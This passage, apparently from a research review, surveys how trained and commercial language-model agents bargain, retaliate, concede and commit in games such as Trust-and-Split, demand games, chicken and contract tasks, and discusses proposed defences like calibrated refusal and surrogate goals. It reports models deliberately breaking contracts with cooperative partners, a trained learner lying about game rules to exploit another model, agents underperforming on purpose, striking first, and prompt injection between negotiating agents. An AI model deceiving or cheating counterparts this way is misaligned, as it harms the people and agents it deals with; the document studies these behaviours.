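| Two greedy agents | 27.5 each | 82.5 each |
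| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 each | 109.8 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 44.9, 37.1 | 134.0, 102.7 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 26.2, 30.0 | 82.0, 86.5 |

Greedy agents gained little from the Advantage Alignment agents. In Trust-and-Split, an honest player that switched permanently to greed after the first round would earn 27.25 against a greedy agent, which would earn 30.0. The measured scores are close to these, so most of the loss probably came from trusting the partner at the start. In one game shown by Piche and colleagues, the Advantage Alignment agent responded to a greedy request by becoming greedy, then returned to cooperating after its partner did.

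The agents also took advantage of cooperators on average, but the averages include two of the eight runs that failed and ended up greedy. If those two scored 27.5 with themselves in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46 with themselves. If the two also treated cooperators as the ordinary greedy agents did, the other six earned about 43 with cooperators, who earned about 44. The failed runs could therefore account for all the exploitation in Trust-and-Split. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation still gives the successful agents about 131 points and the cooperators 114, so even agents that cooperate with each other seem to take some advantage of a partner that never retaliates.

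Piche and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using three seeds for each version. These are the average scores with a copy:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of past agents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

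Without the alignment term, every run became greedy, even though the agents still practiced with a buffer of past versions. That fits the earlier argument about pools of fixed partners, since a saved copy no longer learns. The buffer was essential in Split No-Comm once the alignment term was present, but made almost no difference in Trust-and-Split.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. Agents became greedy when β was too low, and when it was too high, some learned to do badly on purpose, because a negative advantage of their own could make the product in the second term larger. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model used to generate text drifted from those the training code calculated, and the model stopped following the required format. When the researchers tried the Qwen settings on Olmo 3 7B Instruct, all three runs broke down after about 400 training steps and produced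 malformed text. They didn't tune the settings for Olmo, so better ones might work.

Some evidence from other systems suggests that the approach works beyond these games. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* used small neural networks in a similar negotiation game. Agents trained on summed rewards again did well together but lost to selfish agents, and did not learn to retaliate. The paper also covers agents trained on Commons Harvest Open, a Melting Pot game in which seven players can pick apples faster than the bushes regrow them. The best of ten Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63 in the test scenarios, where 1 is the score of Melting Pot's exploiter. One scenario paired five copies of the agent with two players that overharvested.

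### Learners that train against a fixed model

A greedy agent that has finished training can't search for new weaknesses, so Piche and colleagues also trained new, selfish Qwen agents against fixed opponents in Trust-and-Split.

The first opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which the researchers set to think only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the learner began to exploit it, and the gap kept growing. One trick was to misstate the rules of rock, paper, scissors. A learner holding scissors told an opponent holding rock that scissors beats rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and should get them. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this argument, and in the example the researchers examined, it spent its reasoning on arithmetic without considering whether the other player might be lying. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, gave a similar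 result after about 150 steps.

Learners that trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent couldn't exploit it and learned to cooperate. The comparison with the OpenAI models isn't quite even, since the Advantage Alignment agent had trained extensively on Trust-and-Split and they hadn't. But it shows a benefit of reciprocity. In the main results, a greedy agent earned 30.0 with Advantage Alignment agents and a cooperator earned 37.1, so a learner has a reason to cooperate.

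Here the trained agent couldn't change, and its opponent adapted to it. Commitment restraint concerns the reverse case, in which a stranger has locked in a demand for 60 and the trained agent is left to adapt. The Advantage Alignment agent was in that position only in its matches against greedy agents that had finished training.

### Why resisting greed was easy

In Trust-and-Split, an agent loses nothing in the current round by refusing to give way. With the losing hand, it gets no points if it asks for no coins, and 5 points if it asks for all ten against a greedy partner. Asking for all ten also lowers the partner's score by 50 points. Retaliating therefore benefits the agent immediately, even if the partner never changes.

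In the demand game, an agent that refuses an opponent's demand for 60 loses the remaining 40. Trust-and-Split has no such penalty, because its division rule produces a deal whatever the players ask for. An agent could learn to answer high demands with high demands in Trust-and-Split and still accept every ultimatum elsewhere. It could also apply the habit in other games and lock in a counter-demand when someone demands too much, which would be a collapse of restraint.

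Like Melting Pot's hawks, the greedy agents had a fixed habit but weren't committed in the strict sense. The game had no binding move, so the cooperators, the greedy agents and the Advantage Alignment agents all kept every option throughout. They differed in how generous they were and how they responded to others. To test commitment restraint, the game would need a binding move, such as one that visibly fixed a player's requests for all remaining rounds.

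### Negotiation with copies and with people

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) trained GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model, on a game called Deal or No Deal. Two players see five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has private values for them. They talk, then submit private proposals about what each will take. If the proposals don't fit together exactly, the deal fails and both players score zero.

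The researchers varied the objective by changing λ in each player's reward, X + λY, where X is the player's own points and Y is the other player's. With λ at 0, only a player's own points count toward its reward. At 1, both players receive the same reward, and at −1, one player's gain is the other's loss. In each of ten training rounds, the model played 500 games with a copy of itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues that scored above average.

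The table shows average scores before and after training. The highest possible averages with a copy are 7.5 for the first row and 15 for the second.

| Objective | With a copy | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Own points (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Combined points (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

Most of the gains from self-play thus carried over to people, unlike those of the self-play agents in Overcooked. But the models had mainly learned to follow the rules and complete a deal. With λ at 0, the share of games with people that ended in agreement rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. Among the games that ended in agreement, scores with people didn't improve with more training (the correlation was −0.04), so the models hadn't learned to get better terms.

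Strict competition (λ = −1) gave a different result. Copies of the model reached agreement more often as training went on, but the model didn't improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests it failed to agree with people about 95% of the time. It had learned to propose what the *other* player should receive. Two copies could reach a deal because both did this, but the model could not reach one with a stranger who followed the instructions. This convention resembles those of the separately trained cooks, and it appeared even though the model started with knowledge of human language.

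Liao and colleagues' filter would also affect how a model learned to answer a locked demand. A refusal scores zero, so the filter never keeps it. Accepting 40 in the demand game would pass only if the average score was below 40. If successful deals split the total evenly, the average stays below 40 as long as fewer than 80% of games end in a deal. Early in training, when many games fail, the model would therefore learn to give in. Once its copies agreed nearly every time, the filter would discard both refusals and acceptances, and the model would learn nothing more about answering locked demands.

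The people in these games weren't hostile. In the cooperative version, the researchers paid them for the combined score, so they had no reason to exploit the model. Models trained for that version often revealed exactly what each item was worth to them, which would be useful to a selfish opponent.

### Moral rules and replies that training left open

Another way to train cooperation is to reward a model for following a moral principle. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2 2B this way on the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner. They then tested it on that game and four others, including chicken, against a partner that moved at random.

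Their utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points, the same reward Piche and colleagues used for their cooperators. The trained model cooperated almost every time, whatever its partner had just done. It cooperated even in a game where this lowered the combined score it had been trained to increase, because both players would have earned 4 points by choosing the move labeled defection and only 1 by cooperating.

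The other main reward, which the researchers call deontological, deducted 3 points when the model defected against a partner who had just cooperated and gave zero for every other legal move. After its partner defected, the model therefore got the same reward whether it cooperated or defected. During training it came to favor cooperation in general, but in the tests it mostly defected after its partner did. The reward doesn't explain either tendency.

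Restraint training with mild partners would leave a similar gap in how the model responds to a locked-in demand. Tennant and colleagues also found that swapping the meanings of the two action labels used in training changed the models' behavior, because the models had partly learned to prefer a particular word.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about ultimatums. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 worked examples from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. One version learned to maximize its own payoff. The other, the moral version, learned to weight its own payoff equally with what it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy.

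The researchers then asked the models how they would play an ultimatum game, which was not part of their fine-tuning. A proposer offers either an even split of 100 points or an uneven one, and the responder can reject the uneven offer, in which case both players get 10. The table shows how often each responder accepted. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

| Uneven offer (proposer–responder) | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
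|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 65–35 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| 70–30 | 96% | 100% | 96% | 66% |
| 75–25 | 90% | 100% | 24% | 60% |
| 80–20 | 88% | 96% | 14% | 26% |
| 85–15 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

Both fine-tuned versions refused the most uneven offers far more often than the original model did, and neither set of preferences explains why. A self-interested responder should take any of these offers, since even 15 points is more than 10. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues note that a player with the moral preferences should also accept any offer. Fine-tuning on a different game changed the replies to ultimatums in the opposite direction from what the training goals implied.

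The researchers also found that the self-interested version always cooperated when it moved first in the prisoner's dilemma, even when cooperating was a mistake given its stated beliefs. They suggest that the selection of training examples may be responsible, since cooperation was the best opening move in many of them. The refusals may have a similar cause.

The moral version was also rather rigid, though nobody had trained it to hold a position. When it played the self-interested version in a simulated market, where each set prices for 300 rounds, it often settled on one price and barely changed it, while its rival adjusted more.

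The sharp drop at 75–25 shows that self-interested fine-tuning changed the model's response to ultimatums, but a developer who saw only the 60–40 row might conclude that it hadn't. The experiment can't show how either version would treat a real opponent, because the models stated in advance what they would do, each game was separate, and a responder who refused still received 10 points.

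## How current language models respond to hard bargainers

The agents in the last section had trained for the games they played. Most studies of current commercial models test them without training them for the game, against opponents who cheat, attack or never contribute. The results look inconsistent at first, because models give in in some of these games and attack first in others.

### Contracts with partners who cheat

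Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had models play a customer and a caterer who sign a contract and then carry it out over 11 weeks, alternating between payments and deliveries. Nothing enforces the contract, and the two sides can't talk once they have signed. To test how models keep contracts, the researchers generated 180 of them and paired each model with programs that follow fixed rules:

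- The cooperative program keeps its side of the contract until the model breaks it, then stops paying or delivering for good.
- The exploiting program never pays or delivers anything.

The prompts simply told the models to maximize their own payoff. The table shows the share of turns on which each model kept to the contract after the exploiting program had broken it, and how often each model cheated the cooperative program when playing the caterer.

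| Model | Customer still complied after a breach | Caterer still complied after a breach | Caterer's average loss to the exploiter | Caterer cheated a cooperative customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.2% | 9.9% | 19.6 | 41.7% of games |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.8% | 5.8% | 11.4 | 16.1% of games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0 | 28.9% of games |

The models rarely kept serving the exploiter. After it breached, they breached in return in at least 89.5% of games, although Claude Opus 5 was slow to stop serving it.

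The models lost nothing by stopping, however, because any payment or delivery after the other side has quit is a pure loss. Like retaliation in Trust-and-Split, stopping is therefore weak evidence of how a model would answer an ultimatum when refusing would lower its payoff. The exploiting program was also easy to recognize, unlike the trained learner that took coins from GPT-OSS-120B by misstating the rules.

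Cooperative partners fared worse. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated the cooperative caterer in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once the caterer had delivered all the food and had nothing left to withhold. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed about 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of caterers' as deliberate. Easier contracts didn't reduce the cheating. Telling the models not to cheat, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but often reduced their payoffs substantially. Signing a contract therefore doesn't commit these models in the strict sense, and a counterpart who knew this would have little reason to give way when one of them made a firm promise.

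In a separate test, the models negotiated their own contracts, and 159 of 162 talks ended in a deal. About 15% of the deals left at least one side worse off than no deal would have. These deals were concentrated in settings where prices, spoilage and delivery losses varied most, so the models probably misestimated the value of uncertain contracts. A model that makes this mistake may accept bad terms more often when its opponent also bargains hard.

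A simple concession rule tended to reach better contracts than the models did. It starts with a high target, lowers the target as the deadline approaches, and accepts any offer that meets it:

target(t) = floor + (opening − floor) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/β))

The floor is what the agent gets without a deal, T is the last turn, and a lower β means holding out longer. Suppose an agent following this rule plays the 100-unit demand game with an opening target of 60, a floor of 0 and ten turns. If its opponent demands 60 and never changes that demand, the agent accepts 40 on the fourth turn when β is 1 and on the ninth when β is 0.2. It would refuse to the end only if its floor were above 40, so holding out longer doesn't by itself prevent the concession.

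### Chicken, demands and defectors

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison of providers, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves and scripted strategies. The other nine, all leading models, played only the scripts, once each.

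The games include chicken and a version with a heavier penalty for crashing. A risk-taking index, based on how often a model chose the risky option in these games, was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models. Most models therefore swerved nearly every time, whichever company had built them. The index pools all opponents, so the models can't have been swerving only for those who insisted. They would give an easy win both to a committed driver and to one who was merely testing them.

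Providers differed more in the Nash demand game, a version of the 100-unit demand game in which both players name their shares at the same time. Anthropic's models asked for 32% to 41% on average, and OpenAI's newest models asked for more. When models played one another, average demands ranged from 32% to 51%. If a stranger demanded 60 units, a model that asked for 32 would get a deal, though it could have had 40, while a model that asked for 45 would get nothing. At least in the first round, neither model would be responding to the stranger's demand, because the players choose simultaneously.

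Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and aggressiveness in bargaining are separate traits, because models' demands did not vary consistently with their cooperation rates. That would support treating restraint and generosity separately. But the four most cooperative models, all from Anthropic, never played other models, and Anthropic's models made some of the lowest demands.

In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the total, in line with the human average of about 40%. When proposers are this generous, responders rarely face harsh offers. Tests that pair models with each other can therefore miss how they respond to harsh ultimatums, and self-play fails to train those responses for the same reason.

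The models yielded much less in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. The table shows how often some of them cooperated right after their opponent cooperated or defected.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
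| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Twenty of the 25 models cooperated less than 10% of the time after a defection. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation, so an opponent could exploit it by defecting. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern against the extortionate programs in *SODE*.

A company's newer models can be either more cooperative or less cooperative than its older ones. Among OpenAI's small models, overall cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Both trends are less clear when larger models are included. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and cooperation fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparisons between small and large models are unreliable because most of the large ones faced only scripted opponents.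 Claude's large models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than its small ones, but the different opponents could account for part of that gap.

Some models cooperated only while the other side could still respond. The prompts specified when the game would end, and Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation dropped from 54.1% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth and last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly to Gemini when it withheld final payments.

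### Striking first

In Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, models had an incentive to attack before anyone attacked them. Copies of one model chose in each round between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes for each player, from best to worst:

1. Attack while the other does nothing.
2. Neither attacks.
3. Both attack.
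4. Do nothing while the other attacks.

An attack can't be undone, so it is closer to a hasty commitment than any move in the repeated chicken games is. Chupilkin ran four versions of the attack game with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, with 80 games of each.

| Version | Games with an attack | Only one agent attacked | Two or more attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length, no messages | 52 | 25 | 27 |
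| Three agents | 65 | 14 | 51 |
| Two agents told the game lasts ten rounds | 80 | 28 | 52 |
| Two agents who can send messages | 34 | 27 | 7 |

In the basic version, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first round, before the agents had learned anything about each other. GPT-5's stated reason was that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". All the attacks came from the two OpenAI models and Gemini, and they ended 52 of those models' 60 games. Sonnet never attacked in this version, but when the prompt said that the game would last exactly ten rounds, all 20 of its games ended in an attack. A test that left the length open would not have shown this change. The attacks weren't necessarily mistakes. The prompt ranked the outcomes but gave them no numerical values, so nobody can calculate how much a peaceful future was worth.

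Messages made attacks less common, although agents could read each other's messages only from the second round and 33 of the 34 remaining attacks came in the first. The prospect of talking must have made more agents hold back. But agents that held back were not much safer. One-sided attacks rose from 25 to 27, and the share of restrained agents that their opponent attacked fell only from about 31% to 23%. In some games GPT-5 proposed a rule that each side announce any attack one round ahead, which could help only if both sides got through the first round.

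Swerving in chicken and attacking here could come from the same caution. In each game, one move rules out the worst outcome:

| Game | Worst outcome | Move that rules it out | What models usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Both go straight | Swerve | Swerved |
| Prisoner's dilemma, after a defection | Cooperate while the other defects | Defect | Defected |
| First-strike game | Hold back while the other attacks | Attack | Attacked, except Sonnet |

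If caution of this kind carries over to the 100-unit demand game, a model facing a locked demand for 60 would accept the remaining 40 to avoid getting nothing. It would also not lock in first, because two locked demands for 60 leave both sides with nothing. Capitulation would then be the more common failure. In a contest where the slower side loses everything and a clash destroys only part of the prize, the same caution would favor locking in immediately, which is the failure that restraint training targets. Caution can't fully explain Sonnet's behavior, however, because attacking ruled out the worst outcome whether or not Sonnet knew the number of rounds.

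### Partners who never contribute

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) tested whether models adjust to partners who follow a fixed rule. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, each player risks losing whatever it has kept.

In one test, a model played with five scripts that never paid. One player can't reach the 120-unit target alone, so the model's best response was to pay nothing. It couldn't know this at the start, but after six or seven rounds even maximum payments by everyone would have left the pool short. In another test, the five scripts always paid 4 and reached the target without the model's help. The table shows how many units each model paid per game before and after the outcome was certain.

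| Model | Before, scripts never pay | Before, scripts always pay 4 | After, scripts never pay | After, scripts always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

The first three models paid for a while, then stopped when further payments could no longer help. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept paying after that point. Qwen paid a total of about 30 units alongside partners who gave nothing, compared with about 18 in groups of its own copies. Huynh and colleagues note that the prompt didn't display the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of the wasted payments.

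The scripts never demanded anything, so the two models weren't giving in to a threat. Their behavior was closer to a habit of paying. In 1,000 games with scripted partners, the models played perfectly in only 186, and in all of those the best response was the equal share that most of the models tended to pay anyway. An observer who saw such an agent accept a hard bargain could easily mistake this habit for a response to pressure.

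These models overpaid generous partners, while the models in the catering game cheated cooperative ones. The prompts may explain much of the difference. Sajja and Zimmermann told their models to maximize their own payoff, while the standard prompt in the pool game stated that the group "must" reach its target and gave the player no goal of its own. Huynh and colleagues also tested groups of copies of the same model with no risk of loss, where paying was pointless. When neutral instructions added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's payments fell from 18.0 units to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4. Grok 4.20's fell only from 39.8 to 36.7.

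Models' answers to questions about a choice are also a poor guide to how they act when they face it. When asked separately, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which of two plans earned more at each level of risk, but they paid nearly the same amount at all of those levels. The ultimatum experiment with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o only asked the models what they would do.

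### Haggling in ordinary language

Studies of free-form haggling report less about how firm each opponent was. The largest, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents and ran over 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warmer agents did better, although, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms when they made a deal, but they were more likely to end up without one.

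So the other agents didn't simply give in to pressure. An impasse can't show whether they calmly refused, which would be resistance, or turned aggressive themselves, which would be close to a collapse of restraint. Either way, the aggressive side loses the deal, and the competition suggests that this happened often enough to make aggression a poor strategy overall. In Chicken, however, most models seemed to give in, swerving almost every time.

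Agents in the competition also benefited from prompt injection, in which one agent's message contains instructions meant to take control of the other. An agent trained to stay calm under threats could still lose its position this way.

Older models sometimes conceded far too much. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes retail tests in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents were as strong as the seller's. In one sale, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to $900. It gave up $400 of the $500 difference and bound its user to the deal, so an agent can capitulate and commit rashly in the same step.

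Yale University has publicized an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) notes that the announcement didn't name the models or the winner.

In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran markets in which Claude agents traded on behalf of its employees. Participants described the negotiating style they wanted, and the company wrote it into each agent's instructions. Some markets used only Opus, the larger model, and others mixed it with the smaller Haiku.

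In a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. After a short chat about each person's taste, an agent pitched and haggled for them on an open trading floor. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. An agent's ranking of the books agreed with that person's own ranking on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

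Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is consistent with the MIT competition, since a warm style can help even if the model matters more. It is harder to reconcile with the catering game, where an added instruction greatly reduced cheating. Perhaps a prompt can rule out a specific act, such as breaking a contract, more easily than it can make an agent a better haggler. If so, telling an agent never to lock in a demand may work better than telling it to stand firm against an opponent who has locked one in. The book market could not test the instruction to stand firm well, because an agent that disliked one offer could look for another partner.

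## Proposed answers to a locked-in demand

An agent that has learned restraint needs a way to respond to a stranger who has locked in a demand for 60 of the 100 units. One proposal is for the agent to refuse sometimes, because always accepting encourages larger demands. Other proposals reduce the harm from failed talks or change how the parties make binding commitments.

### Refusing at random

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed accepting unfair demands at random, just rarely enough that they don't pay. If an even split is fair, the agent accepts a demand for d units, where d is above 50, with a probability slightly below

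50/d

The stranger then earns slightly less than 50 on average from any such demand, so it would have done better to ask for 50. The table shows the limiting case.

| Stranger demands | Agent accepts at most | Agent's average | Cost compared with always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 90.9% | 40.9 | 4.1 |
| 60 | 83.3% | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| 70 | 71.4% | 21.4 | 8.6 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 95 | 52.6% | 2.6 | 2.4 |

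The agent resists without collapse because it locks in no counter-demand and stays willing to split evenly. But further training for reward would gradually remove the refusals, so developers would have to reward the agent for following the rule itself. Advantage Alignment can teach an agent to refuse, but it isn't designed to produce a particular refusal rate.

People already refuse at close to the required rate. LessWrong's entry *ultimatum game* lists figures from one experiment in which 96% of responders accepted $5 out of $10, 79% accepted $4 and 45% accepted $3. A proposer who kept $6 would have averaged $4.74, just below the $4.80 from offering an even split. Responders who did well on a test of reflective thinking were easier to exploit. They accepted $4 about 92% of the time, so a proposer who kept $6 would have averaged $5.52 against them.

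The version of GPT-4o that Lu, Dhanda and colleagues fine-tuned on moral preferences also refused uneven offers often enough to make an even split better for the proposer, though the training didn't aim for this. Each side got 10 points after a refusal. Based on the model's stated answers, every uneven offer they tested would have earned a proposer less on average than the 50 points from an even split, although demands for 65 and 70 came within half a point. With the original GPT-4o, a proposer who demanded 80 would have earned about 77 points on average.

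### Disagreement, ignorance and immovable opponents

Calibrated refusal measures demands against a fair share, and the stranger may have a different share in mind. Suppose it sincerely believes that it deserves 60 and follows the same rule. The agent accepts the stranger's demand for 60 five times in six, and the stranger accepts the agent's demand for 50 four times in five, so they lose a sixth or a fifth of their deals, depending on who makes the demand. Two agents that each insisted on their own norm would lose every deal. Norm-adaptive agents would lose fewer deals than agents using calibrated refusal, but they reward a counterpart for insisting.

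*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) offers an earlier way to handle disagreement, without randomness. It suggests that an agent accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. In its example, two players would each get 12 points by cooperating throughout and 8 by never cooperating. An agent should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other player 14, but it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other player. The other player gains nothing by exaggerating its idea of fairness, because 11 is less than the 12 it would get from full cooperation.

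In the demand game, the agent could accept 40 if the stranger took only 48 and they threw away the other 12. A stranger locked into 60 can't take that deal, so the method suits opponents who can still change their demand. It also assumes the fair point is given. Yudkowsky called that point "magical", since there is no standard scale for comparing two agents' utilities.

A reader suggested a less wasteful version, in which each side gets the share that the other side thinks is fair for it. The agent would then get 40 and the stranger 50. But if the stranger claimed that 70 was fair, it would still get 50, while the agent's share would fall to 30. Another reader objected that a counterpart with nothing to lose might well make that claim.

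Calibrated refusal deters only strangers who know about it before they commit to a demand. A stranger who thinks the agent accepts 95% of the time expects 57 from demanding 60, whatever the true rate. Strangers can correct that belief only slowly from past behavior, since it takes a few hundred encounters to tell an 80% acceptance rate from an 85% one. A counterpart that can read the agent's code could learn the rate at once.

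Refusal also can't change the demand of an opponent that is already committed. Suppose some strangers demand 60 regardless, while the rest choose between 60 and 50 after learning the agent's policy. An agent that always accepts gets 40 from everyone. An agent that follows the rule gets about 33 from the committed strangers and 50 from the rest, so it does better if fewer than 60% of strangers are committed.

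Making an exception for immovable opponents could restart commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that superintelligent AIs could avoid these races by settling their demands before examining each other, but its author later found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could decide to yield to any opponent that committed before that opponent could have known about this exception. The agent would do better against such opponents without seeming to encourage more of them. But committing in ignorance would then become the winning strategy, so agents would again race to commit.

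One reply is that the refusal is aimed at the earlier decision to lock in the demand, which someone made while other options were open. This works if whoever made that decision took likely refusals into account. But an opponent may reason that adjusting to other agents' policies would weaken its bargaining position, and lock in 60 for the same reason that the agent fixed its refusal rate. The agent then refuses one time in six, and when it does, neither side gets anything.

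### Surrogate goals

Safe Pareto improvements are meant to reduce the damage from such clashes without changing what anyone demands. A *surrogate goal* does this by giving an agent an extra concern, so that threats target that concern instead of what the agent's owner really values. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016.

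Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a case in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob is unharmed. This works only if Alice believes the agent will treat the two threats alike.

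The researchers tried to produce this behavior in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now old models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. In early tests, even strong models often gave in to the pointless threats as much as to the ordinary ones, and some models seemed never to give in to any threat. The researchers had to adjust the prompts before they could test surrogate goals.

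Simply explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Two other methods came much closer to making models treat both threats alike:

- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 to answer the money-burning threat as it had answered the ordinary one.
- A three-step procedure used separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and answer the translation. The model that answered never saw the original.

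Fine-tuning matched the responses slightly better, but the three-step procedure had fewer side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the procedure shifted the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. But with GPT-3.5, it produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to do the translation.

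An agent with a surrogate goal responds to threats against that goal the same way it already responds to other threats. If it gives in to every threat, it will also give in to threats to burn money, and remain just as exploitable. In the demand game, the stranger threatens only the loss of the deal, so there is no separate harm for a surrogate goal to redirect.

### Renegotiation programs

A *renegotiation program* keeps an agent's original demand but adds a less harmful fallback if negotiation fails. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share whatever happens. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands conflict, so B triggers the device.

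With renegotiation programs, A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. But if each can see that the other's program also renegotiates, each responds to the failed talks by attempting a takeover without doomsday devices. That is still a conflict, but both prefer it to the original outcome. If either side's program doesn't renegotiate, the other acts on its original instructions.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, worked out when agents would choose such programs for selfish reasons. In their model, each side submits a program that can read the other's code. If the two programs propose the same improvement, both sides do at least as well as they would have with their original strategies. If they don't, each plays its original strategy, so neither side is worse off for trying to renegotiate. This argument assumes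 that nobody treats an agent worse merely for being willing to renegotiate.

The two sides might still propose different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on the other's program. Under a further assumption that opponents won't punish certain additions to the set, they prove that each player will choose a program that secures at least

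min over efficient outcomes a of uᵢ(a)

where uᵢ(a) is player i's payoff from outcome a, and the efficient outcomes are the Pareto-optimal ones. This minimum is what a player would get by conceding completely. In the game of chicken from the introduction, it limits the loss from a clash to 1 instead of 10. In the demand game it guarantees nothing, because a 100–0 split is efficient. If nobody could demand more than 60, it would guarantee 40, so two agents that had both locked in 60 would get 40 each and waste 20.

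CLR now doubts parts of this result. The program behind the guarantee offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same general kind of program, however aggressively that opponent bargains, so opponents risk little by demanding more. Agents may also judge each other by crude signs, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements, and bargain harder against those that do. The model also assumes that both sides commit independently, but a stranger who locks in 60 in view of the agent has moved first. CLR's unpublished work suggests that the core argument also holds when one side commits first, but the researchers still need to check this.

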